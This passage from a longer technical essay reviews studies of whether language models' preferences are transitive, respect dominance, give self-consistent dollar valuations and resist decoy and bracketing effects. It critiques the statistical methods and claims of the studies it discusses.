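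The most widely noticed result in "Utility Engineering" is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper infers this from curves fitted to the model's utilities for different numbers of lives, and notes that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked outright. We can't tell from a low rate of preference cycles whether to believe the inferred trade-off or the denial.

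#### Order effects and indifference

Before fitting the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". The researchers interpret this as a learned way to express indifference when a prompt forces a choice. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit much better after averaging.

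But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a bias toward one label or position, because the bias cancels out. An experimenter could distinguish indifference from bias by adding 10 dollars to one of the outcomes. An indifferent model should then choose the improved outcome in both orders, whereas a biased one might keep choosing "A".

They also tested whether GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities stayed the same in seven languages, with typing errors, with other wordings and labels, and after long excerpts from software projects. The utilities remained highly correlated. However, the correlation across such different outcomes can be high even if many similar outcomes change order. Suppose the underlying utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version of the prompt shifts every utility by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two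 versions is then 0.96, but two outcomes whose underlying utilities differ by 0.2 change order between versions 36% of the time.

### A test of strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues used 50 items in each of four tasks. Given two items at a time, the models had to choose the city with more inhabitants, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the pedestrian a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

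For every triple of items, they ordered the items by their average win rate and measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell short of what strong transitivity requires. They then averaged the shortfall over all triples T:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

Here pᵢⱼ is the rate at which the model chooses i over j. If the model chooses A over B in 70% of draws, B over C in 80%, and A over C in 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

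Some shortfall would appear by chance even if a model followed fixed scores. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve on which an item's probability of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows. They drew 1,000 artificial data sets from this curve and compared the shortfalls in those sets with the shortfall in the real data. The curve can otherwise take any shape, so the test does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula.

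The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. Within a single wording and order, the median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

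Chawla and colleagues' test rules out Bradley–Terry but not the model fitted in *Utility Engineering*, though they count the latter among the models they reject. The test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option, whereas *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own variance. A model with separate variances can violate strong transitivity, as the earlier example with one very noisy option showed. The test also uses the lead in average win rate in place of the lead in score, which Chawla and colleagues justify only for scores that are close together.

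### How many orderings?

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each had its own scores and its own share of pure coin flips. They summarized the result as an effective number of orderings, calculated from the weights wₖ as

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k w_k \ln w_k\right)$$

The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Pooled human answers to the Moral Machine required three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The first ordering favors sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favors sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the first.

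The table compares the effective number with the excess shortfall for some of the combinations:

| Model | Task | Effective orderings | Excess shortfall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Moral Machine | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Moral Machine | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Moral Machine | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral Machine | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | City populations | 4.86 | 6.3 |
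| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Half-lives | 1.00 | 4.1 |

DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of 5. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but struggled with five, so we should read 4.89 as "many" rather than as an exact count.

Multiple orderings cannot fully explain the violations, because OLMo had one of the largest shortfalls on half-lives, where the fit had only one ordering. An effective number of 1 means that additional orderings did not improve the fit enough to receive any weight. The one ordering may still fit poorly, especially since the coin-flip term can account for choices that contradict it.

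Where the fit found one ordering, violations may occur because some options are noisier than others, as in the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues, or because models choose more decisively between similar options. Many Moral Machine items describe the same kind of pedestrian crossing legally or illegally. Suppose a model sacrifices an executive crossing illegally rather than one crossing legally in 99% of draws. It sacrifices the executive crossing legally rather than an old woman in 60% of draws, and the executive crossing illegally rather than the old woman in 65%. Strong transitivity requires at least 99% for the last pair, so this is a large violation, even though the model has one sensible ranking and no cycle.

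Third, the model may apply different criteria to different pairs, like the academic who chooses by prestige when salaries are close. This can produce nearly certain cycles, which no mixture of orderings can do. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise and comparisons on several dimensions as alternatives to their account, and say that their method cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. It would help to check whether the violations are concentrated in triples with two similar items.

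Multiple orderings in a fit need not represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have recalled one city's population unreliably. It ranked Denver third by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the dominant one. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

The orderings may also come partly from the prompts. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders, with no term for wording or order. If a model followed one ranking in one wording and a different ranking in another, fitting the pooled data would take two orderings, even if the model never switched between them within a single prompt.

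When Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs, the mixture usually predicted the model's choices on them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. Chawla and colleagues say the other two tasks showed little gain because the fits there had nearly one ordering, but they report 4.86 orderings for OLMo on city populations and 3.49 on jokes.

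### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two one-sentence scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing. A set consisted of seven scenes, one for each principle, and so had 21 pairs. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 12 sets per model. The numbers of sets that passed each test were:

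| Model | Weak transitivity | 90% test | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 90% test requires the model to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 90% in all 21 pairs. It mostly measures decisiveness, since following the ranking with 85% probability in just one pair makes the whole set fail. DeepSeek usually had a consistent ranking but never passed the test.

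The weak test is also strict, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had exactly one such triple. Across all 60 sets, 39 of 2,100 triples (1.9%) formed a cycle, which is not far from the result of Mazeika and colleagues. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, only 70% of sets would pass. A model with random preferences would pass in 0.24% of sets.

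The two rates aren't exactly comparable. Mazeika and colleagues included cycles caused by sampling, while Wasson and colleagues considered only which answer was more probable. But Wasson and colleagues chose scenes of similar severity, so their comparisons were probably closer than one between a kayak and an asteroid. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, choices between investment portfolios also had few cycles, with transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1.000.

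#### Near misses in the mixture test

A set of choices can fail the mixture test even if it is almost perfectly ordered. Suppose a model mostly follows the ranking ABC, and let e be its error rate for each pair, meaning the probability that it chooses the lower-ranked option. The inequality that every mixture of orderings must satisfy then becomes

$$e_{AC} \le e_{AB} + e_{BC}$$

If a model errs in 0.01% of draws between A and B, 0.01% between B and C, and 0.1% between A and C, no mixture of orderings can produce its choices exactly, but a user would almost never notice the difference.

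Llama 4, for example, passed the 90% test in one set, so each of its 21 probabilities in that set was within 10 percentage points of what a single fixed ranking would give. It still failed the mixture test there, as it did in all of its other sets.

The number of equally minor failures among the 47 depends on how much error the test allowed. Wasson and colleagues allowed a small tolerance for rounding, but their paper has a placeholder symbol where the value should be. They have published all 60 lists of probabilities, so anyone can repeat the test with a chosen tolerance, such as one or five percentage points. Until someone does, 13 is best read as the number of sets that fit a mixture almost exactly.

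#### What this means for Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues that a model can be semantically coherent, which for preferences means fitting a mixture of orderings, and still choose in cycles under greedy decoding. Such a model would pass the mixture test and fail the weak one. None of the 60 sets had this combination:

| | Passes mixture test | Fails mixture test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes weak test | 13 | 23 |
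| Fails weak test | 0 | 24 |

None of the 24 sets with cycles fit a mixture within the tolerance, and all 13 sets that did fit one had transitive greedy choices. The cycles therefore look more like those in the earlier three-prompt example, where each question produces its own ranking, than like Condorcet's paradox. Another 23 sets had transitive greedy choices but probabilities that were not semantically coherent, which is the opposite of what Goldstein describes.

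This result suggests that real models rarely meet the condition exactly, and that their choices are cyclic for other reasons. A looser tolerance could weaken this conclusion by moving some of the 24 cyclic sets into the empty cell. The result doesn't refute his argument, which concerns models that meet the condition and spread their probability over suitable orderings.

### What averaging can hide

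Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 lists of probabilities. Four of the five models then passed both the weak and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had not passed the mixture test in any single set. Their averaged rankings were also very similar, with violations of physical care ranked worst and violations of loyalty least bad. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that these models share a stable moral hierarchy.

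If two lists of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of orderings, their average does too, because drawing from the two mixtures equally often produces that average. Lists that don't fit a mixture can also have an average that does. For example, if a model reverses all its preferences when the presentation order changes, its averages are all 50%, and a mixture that uses every ordering equally often produces the same averages.

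Weak transitivity can fail when choices are averaged across sets, even if it holds within each set. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Wasson and colleagues say that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking does not match the model's ranking in any single set. Their detailed results support this for DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity in both presentation orders. Its average therefore reflects at least some of its actual choices.

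Of the 30 rankings (or lists of cycles), 26 (87%) changed with the presentation order, though some of the changes were very small. At the first level of severity, for example, GPT-5.2's two rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring principles. In eight cases, the set passed the weak test under one presentation order but not the other.

Some of the larger changes are suspicious. At the fifth level of severity, Gemini's ranking in the original order is identical to GPT-5.2's, but its ranking in the reversed order is one swap of adjacent items away from the mirror image. The same is true of Llama 4 at that level and of Grok at the first. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible rankings are within one such swap of a given mirror image, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

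A strong preference for one position is also an unlikely explanation. If the principles appeared in the same order at every level, it would give a model the same ranking each time, but the models' rankings vary. An error in the analysis could produce mirror-image rankings. If a program swapped the scenes but did not switch the labels back for some models, it would record their preferences in reverse. This error would not change the 60 pass-or-fail results, because a reversed ranking passes the same tests, but it would greatly exaggerate the effect of presentation order and distort the averages. The published data should make it easy to check for this error.

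Mazeika and colleagues averaged less, combining only different orders and repetitions of the same pair. Their utilities can still hide a dependence on order, so a model asked once, in one order, may make a different choice from the one the averaged utilities imply.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbots gave a better answer. To save work, they may compare every chatbot with a single baseline and rank the chatbots by how often they beat that baseline. According to Chawla and colleagues, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) showed that judges' preferences are not transitive, so these rankings depend on which baseline is used.

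The ranking of two chatbots can depend on the baseline even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a judge prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y in 55% of draws. Against baseline P, X wins 60% and Y wins 70%, so Y ranks higher. Against baseline Q, X wins 70% and Y wins 60%, so X ranks higher. Weak transitivity still holds, because X beats Y and both chatbots beat both baselines.

Strong transitivity would prevent the reversal, because it guarantees that if X beats Y at least half the time, X does at least as well as Y against every baseline. For instance, since X beats Y and Y beats P in 70% of draws, X would have to beat P in at least 70%. The violations that Chawla and colleagues measured therefore matter for leaderboards even when no cycle appears. Weak transitivity may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid a money pump.

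### Do the sizes of preferences agree?

Some programs ask a language model how much a user would pay for something, then treat the answers as the user's utilities. This requires the dollar amounts to agree with each other, as well as a consistent ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and asked two kinds of question in separate conversations.

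Suppose flight X costs 300 dollars and flight Y costs 400, and the model's answers are that the person would pay at most 350 for X and 480 for Y. X would then leave her 50 dollars better off and Y 80, so she would be indifferent if Y cost 30 dollars more. The second kind of question is a direct request for this amount. If the model's average answer is not 30, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. If the average is negative, its answers to the two kinds of question favor different flights.

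Ford and colleagues found the dollar values that best fit each model's answers, and measured the error that remained as a percentage of the average listed price. They also compared the two kinds of question for 48 pairs of offers:

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs with a significant disagreement | Pairs with opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
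| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The size of the errors is more informative than whether disagreements are significant, because trained models almost never satisfy exact equalities between prompts, and enough repetitions would reveal some disagreement in any of them. Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more between repetitions, which makes disagreements harder to detect.

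Most disagreements did not change which offer the model favored. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers in only 1 to 6 of the 48 pairs (2% to 12.5%). A model can therefore have a fairly stable ranking and still give dollar amounts that cannot be reliably added or subtracted.

The disagreements can also add up. In a smaller test, Ford and colleagues changed one feature of an apartment or flight in steps, such as floor area or travel time, and asked a model for the price difference at each step. They then compared the total with the model's answer for the whole change. GPT-OSS 120B's average discrepancy rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16, and GPT-5.5's rose from 6% to 12%. The test used only four sequences, but the results suggest that a seller could get a different total from a model by splitting one upgrade into many small ones.

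Some of the disagreement may be rational. The question about the maximum price includes no listed price, while the direct comparison includes two, and a model could take a high price as a sign of quality. This may matter most for the hotels, whose offers included a half-star room for 1,000 dollars a night. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person however much she has already spent. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed. The results therefore do not show whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

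### Does reasoning make choices more transitive?

Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and Mazeika and colleagues asked for only a letter as the answer. In the other two experiments, some of the models reasoned before they answered and still violated the conditions.

Chawla and colleagues tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B. GPT-OSS had some of the smallest excess shortfalls, between 1.2 and 2.6 percentage points depending on the task, while OLMo had some of the largest, between 5.8 and 9.2. Gemma 3 12B, which answers without a separate reasoning phase, ranged from 2.4 to 8.6. Differences in size and training could easily explain this spread.

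The dollar amounts are weak evidence that reasoning helps. Llama 3.3 70B has no reasoning mode, and Ford and colleagues switched off Qwen's. These two models had the largest errors for flights and hotels. But Llama is also the oldest of the six, and Qwen did better for apartments than GPT-OSS 120B, which does reason.

A better test would give the same model the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and sample complete answers instead of reading label probabilities after a single reasoning trace. With 100 answers per question, the standard error of each probability is at most five percentage points. Repeating all 252 questions that Wasson and colleagues asked each model would then take 25,200 answers, slightly fewer than the 27,000 that Ford and colleagues collected for their main experiment.

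## Do models reject dominated options?

When a single question offers a better and a worse option, the language models tested so far nearly always favor the better one. They may still choose a dominated combination when its parts come up in separate conversations, because neither question shows the whole combination. Experimenters have tested single questions in some detail, but we know of no published test of dominated combinations.

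### Twelve models choose a portfolio

In mid-2026, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio only by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%). The models had to answer with a single letter, and each question ran in its own session. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the letters. For the five proprietary ones, they mostly drew 20 to 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on six properties:

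- Completeness is the total probability of the permitted letters.
- Label invariance, which they call reflexivity, compares two letters that stand for the same portfolio. The score is 1 if both letters are equally likely and 0 if one has all the probability.
- Dominance is the share of pairs in which the model gives the mean-risk dominant portfolio the higher probability.
- Transitivity covers triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The score is the share of these in which the third choice agrees.
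- Continuity means that as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference to better, the model is indifferent at some point on the way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns a third portfolio that both of the others dominate. If adding it changes the odds between the original two by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r).

Every model scored 1.000 on continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that were not answers. The other scores were:

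| Model | Dominance | Transitivity | Label invariance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
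| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

No model preferred a dominated portfolio, and the open models also scored perfectly with two other wordings. Buchanan and Foster write that the models "uniformly respect stochastic dominance", but they tested mean-risk dominance, a different property. If two returns follow bell curves with different spreads, neither stochastically dominates the other, because the wider curve gives a better chance of an extreme gain.

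Their text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, completing a cycle in one of every seven chains. Choosing by coin flip would score 0.5, because the measure excludes triples that cannot form a cycle. The scores also don't reflect how strong each preference is, so they are compatible with the violations of strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found.

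Gemma 4's score of 0.000 for label invariance means that when both letters stood for the same portfolio, one letter got less than 0.03% of their joint probability. Gemma favored the second position, while the other open models favored the first. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that listing order also affects choices between different portfolios, although they see no economic consequence in the label invariance result because the portfolios are identical. For the seven open models, order decided the choice in none of 1,260 pairs with a dominant portfolio, 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and 42% of pairs with about equal estimated utility.

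### A perfect score can hide frequent errors

The dominance score does not depend on how large the better portfolio's logit lead is. A lead of 5 would mean only about 7 errors in 1,000 draws, but some of the models have much smaller leads.

To estimate the leads, Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. The utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

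$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

and the logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in their utilities. A larger β means more risk aversion, and a larger κ means more decisive choices. The twelve models had values of β between 0.003 and 0.011. The values of κ differed far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4.

Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 9% with a standard deviation of 25%. The formula predicts that Gemma 4 picks the worse portfolio in 5% of draws and Llama 3.1 8B in 47%. If the better portfolio instead returns 18% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the worse one 2% with a standard deviation of 55%, Llama would still pick the worse one in 18% of draws. These predictions are extrapolations, because Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula to pairs without a dominant portfolio. But they show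 that two models with the same perfect score can differ greatly in how often they would choose the worse portfolio for a user.

The score also combines both listing orders. Llama 3.1 8B adds about 0.17 to the logit gap in favor of whichever portfolio comes first, but the better portfolio leads by only 0.11 in the first example. The formula predicts that Llama would favor the worse portfolio if it came first. Listing order never decided a choice in the 1,260 dominance pairs, so either the better portfolios in those pairs had larger leads or the formula is inaccurate for close pairs.

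### Dominated options can change other choices

Adding a portfolio that nobody should choose changed every model's odds of picking one of the other two portfolios over the other. Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in these odds by a factor of about 15, or 2.7 in log-odds.

A change of this size reverses a preference only if the original log-odds were smaller than the change. If the log-odds of X over Y fall from 5 to 2.3, the odds drop from 148:1 to 10:1, but the model still chooses X in 91% of draws. If they fall from 2 to −0.7, the model now prefers Y. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of preferences stayed relatively stable while their strength changed, and that the instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. They do not say how many preferences reversed.

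They suggest that sensitivity to position also causes the low independence scores, but decisiveness explains them better, at least for the open models. They write that the scores "covary strongly" with label invariance, but the correlation is only about 0.24 across the twelve models in their table. Among the open models, those with a larger κ have lower independence scores (rank correlation −0.96), though the five proprietary models do not follow this pattern. If a third option shrinks every logit gap by a tenth, a gap of 20 shrinks by 2 but a gap of 1 shrinks by only 0.1, so the model with the smaller gap gets a much better score. Gemma 4's score therefore doesn't show that irrelevant options reverse its choices more easily than Llama's.

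In these menus, both original portfolios dominate the third, so its presence gives no reason to favor either of them. A decoy is an option that only one of the others dominates. Suppose candidate X has more experience and candidate Y has better test results. A third candidate, slightly worse than X in both respects but more experienced than Y, may make X look better by comparison. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found this attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The effect was strongest when the favored candidate strictly dominated the decoy, and it varied with the occupation and the decoy's exact qualifications. For example, GPT-4 showed no effect in an initial test with mechanical engineers.

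Both of those models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. But a decoy can change which of the other options a model chooses even if the model never chooses the decoy, so a perfect dominance score doesn't protect against this effect. A seller who writes the list of options could use a decoy to steer a model that buys on someone else's behalf.

### Training a model to a chosen attitude to risk

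Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one moderately risk-averse. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that the target utility implies, and adjusted the weights to bring the model's gap closer to it. Additional penalties discouraged the model from favoring a position, giving probability to other tokens, or changing its odds when a dominated third option appeared. They then tested the tuned models on new menus:

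| | Original | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Measured κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Dominance | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Label invariance | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

These differences in β have large practical effects. Suppose an investor holds a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 10%. With the original model's β, she would demand a return of about 20% to accept a standard deviation of 30%. With a β of 0.0045 she would demand 14%, and with 0.0001 only 10.1%.

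By Buchanan and Foster's standard errors, both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals of the measured values, although the paper says they lie inside. Each target is about four standard errors from its measured value. The higher target is still only 1.3% away and the lower one 13%, so the training worked well for practical purposes.

It also made the model's choices less random. In the example with returns of 10% and 9%, the formula predicts that the more risk-averse version would choose the worse portfolio in 20% of draws and the nearly risk-neutral version in 27%, compared with 47% before. The dominance score was already perfect, so it could not show this improvement.

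Independence fell as the target value of κ rose. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions with the lower β, which scored 0.948 for independence with a κ target of 1, 0.857 with a target of 2 and 0.496 with a target of 4. This supports the explanation that the index penalizes decisive models.

It is less clear whether the trained attitude holds outside the training format. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same figures to the original Llama model in a compact table, its measured β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. They tested different wordings only on the original models.

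### Does reasoning help?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that reason before answering with models that answer at once. They tested the four axioms that together imply expected utility theory, and allowed "A", "B" or "Indifferent" as answers:

- For completeness, a model had to make the same choice in both listing orders and could not call the options incomparable.
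- For transitivity, its choices among three options, such as lying to save a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, could not form a cycle.
- For continuity, it chose between a sure 20 dollars and a gamble on 30 or 10 dollars. As the chance of 30 dollars rose in steps of five percentage points, its preference had to switch exactly once.
- For independence, mixing both gambles with the same third gamble could not reverse its preference. This is a different condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives.

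Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models complied more often than models without reasoning, across model families and sizes, though they publish the scores only as charts. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail to meet even basic requirements of rationality and are therefore unsuitable for economic or strategic decisions.

This is compatible with the perfect dominance scores of Buchanan and Foster's models, none of which reasoned. A model can recognize every dominated portfolio and still fail the completeness test whenever two options are close, because listing order then decides its choice.

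The tests of continuity and independence also show little about a model's own preferences, because the prompts included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. In the sample question for independence, both options have a 33% chance of paying $10. Otherwise, the first pays $30 and the second pays $20. The first option stochastically dominates the second, so a model can answer correctly by choosing the dominant option, even if its preferences violate independence in harder cases.

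A prompt can lead a model to choose a dominated option even when the model's reasoning includes the relevant calculation. Tak and colleagues instructed Qwen3 4B to act like a frightened person and asked which of two actions was morally better. One would save one life for sure, while the other had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second action saves more lives in every case. The model correctly calculated that it would save an average of 3.5 lives, but chose the first because a frightened person might prefer certainty. When told to act angry, it chose correctly. This is a single sample, and the model was arguably following its instructions.

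Buchanan and Foster found that asking four small open models for an explanation before their answer increased position bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing an option first affected the choice about as much as raising its expected return by 4.5 percentage points without an explanation, and by 14 points with one. Prompting a model to explain its answer may therefore be a poor substitute for training it to reason.

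### Dominance in games

In a game, an action is dominated if another action gives the player a better result whatever the opponent does. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic rationality, covers dominance in games but not between gambles. One of its tests is the iterated removal of dominated actions. The player crosses out each side's dominated actions, checks whether any remaining actions have become dominated, and repeats.

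On a scale where 0 means guessing, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.067 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.073. However, both scored below 0 on the simpler task of picking the best reply to a known action, so they may have had trouble reading the payoff table. These results are weak evidence about current models. *STEER*'s successor, Raman, Lundy and colleagues' *STEER-ME* (2025), tests supply and demand instead. *GENSTRAT* (2026), whose latest runs include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reports that hard games still separate models but easy ones no longer do. It does not test dominance as such.

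### When two reasonable choices form a dominated pair

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can choose a dominated combination without choosing a dominated option in either decision. In a version with small stakes, a person faces two decisions at once, and the gambles are independent:

- Decision 1: gain 2.40 dollars for sure (A), or take a 25% chance of gaining 10 dollars (B).
- Decision 2: lose 7.50 dollars for sure (C), or take a 75% chance of losing 10 dollars (D).

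A is reasonable for someone who will give up 10 cents on average for certainty. D is reasonable for someone who would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. But B and C together are always 10 cents better than A and D at the same odds:

| Choices | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | +2.40 | −7.60 |
| B and C | +2.50 | −7.50 |

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) reports that more than 28% of subjects chose A and D in the original experiments and a 2009 follow-up. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) notes that they did so even though the instructions told them to examine both decisions first. Experiments in the 2020 paper suggest that most people either combine such decisions fully or treat them as entirely separate (narrow bracketing).

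*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) defines narrow bracketing as choosing in such a way that changing the options in one decision never changes the choice in the other. A language model that receives the two decisions in separate conversations without shared memory always meets this definition, because its logits depend only on the context it is given. Better training therefore cannot make the model coordinate its choices across those conversations.

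Some attitudes to risk let an agent make two decisions separately without doing worse. A risk-neutral agent can add up expected values, so the best choice in one decision doesn't depend on the other. An agent with exponential utility, −e^(−ax), where x is the amount of money and a is a positive constant, can also optimize two independent gambles separately, because their combined expected utility is, apart from its sign, the product of their separate expected utilities. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that bracketing cannot affect the choices of an agent that always respects dominance.

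The utility function that Buchanan and Foster trained into Llama is neither linear nor exponential, so even an agent that follows it perfectly can choose a dominated pair of options. For example, with β = 0.0045, even odds and amounts in percent of an account, the agent prefers a sure gain of 39.4 (utility 32.41) to a gamble on gaining 30 or 50 (utility 32.35). In a separate conversation, it prefers a gamble on losing 10 or 30 (utility −22.25) to a sure loss of 20.5 (utility −22.39). Together, these choices leave it with a gain of 9.4 or 29.4, while the two options it rejected would have given it 9.5 or 29.5 at the same odds. Its choices are transitive and respect dominance within each question, so none of the six indices would detect the problem.

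Reasoning models may be less likely to choose the dominated pair. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to maximize expected value when the prompts set no goal. Such a model would choose B over A, since B is worth 2.50 dollars on average.

An experimenter could test this by presenting Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions in three ways. The first is to ask about each decision in a separate conversation. The answers are then independent, so a model that chooses A 80% of the time and D 80% of the time ends up with the dominated pair 64% of the time. The second is to put both decisions in one prompt, which gives the model the information it needs to coordinate its choices. Andrews and Sarkar's results give some reason to expect this to help, since GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became almost coherent when they asked for all of them together. The third is to offer the combined outcomes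 directly. If a model rejects the dominated combination there but still chooses A and D when both decisions share a prompt, it can recognize dominance but does not add up the outcomes on its own.

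## Do models stay consistent over time?

In one narrow sense, every language model is consistent over time, whatever its weights. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Blondel, Sander and colleagues point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025) that this chain rule works in both directions. Every set of next-token probabilities yields exactly one distribution over complete texts, and every distribution that gives each text some probability yields exactly one set of next-token probabilities. Suppose someone uses the distribution over complete texts to calculate in advance how likely the model is to write "repairs" at a certain point in a text. If the model reaches that point, the network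 outputs the same probability, apart from small numerical errors.

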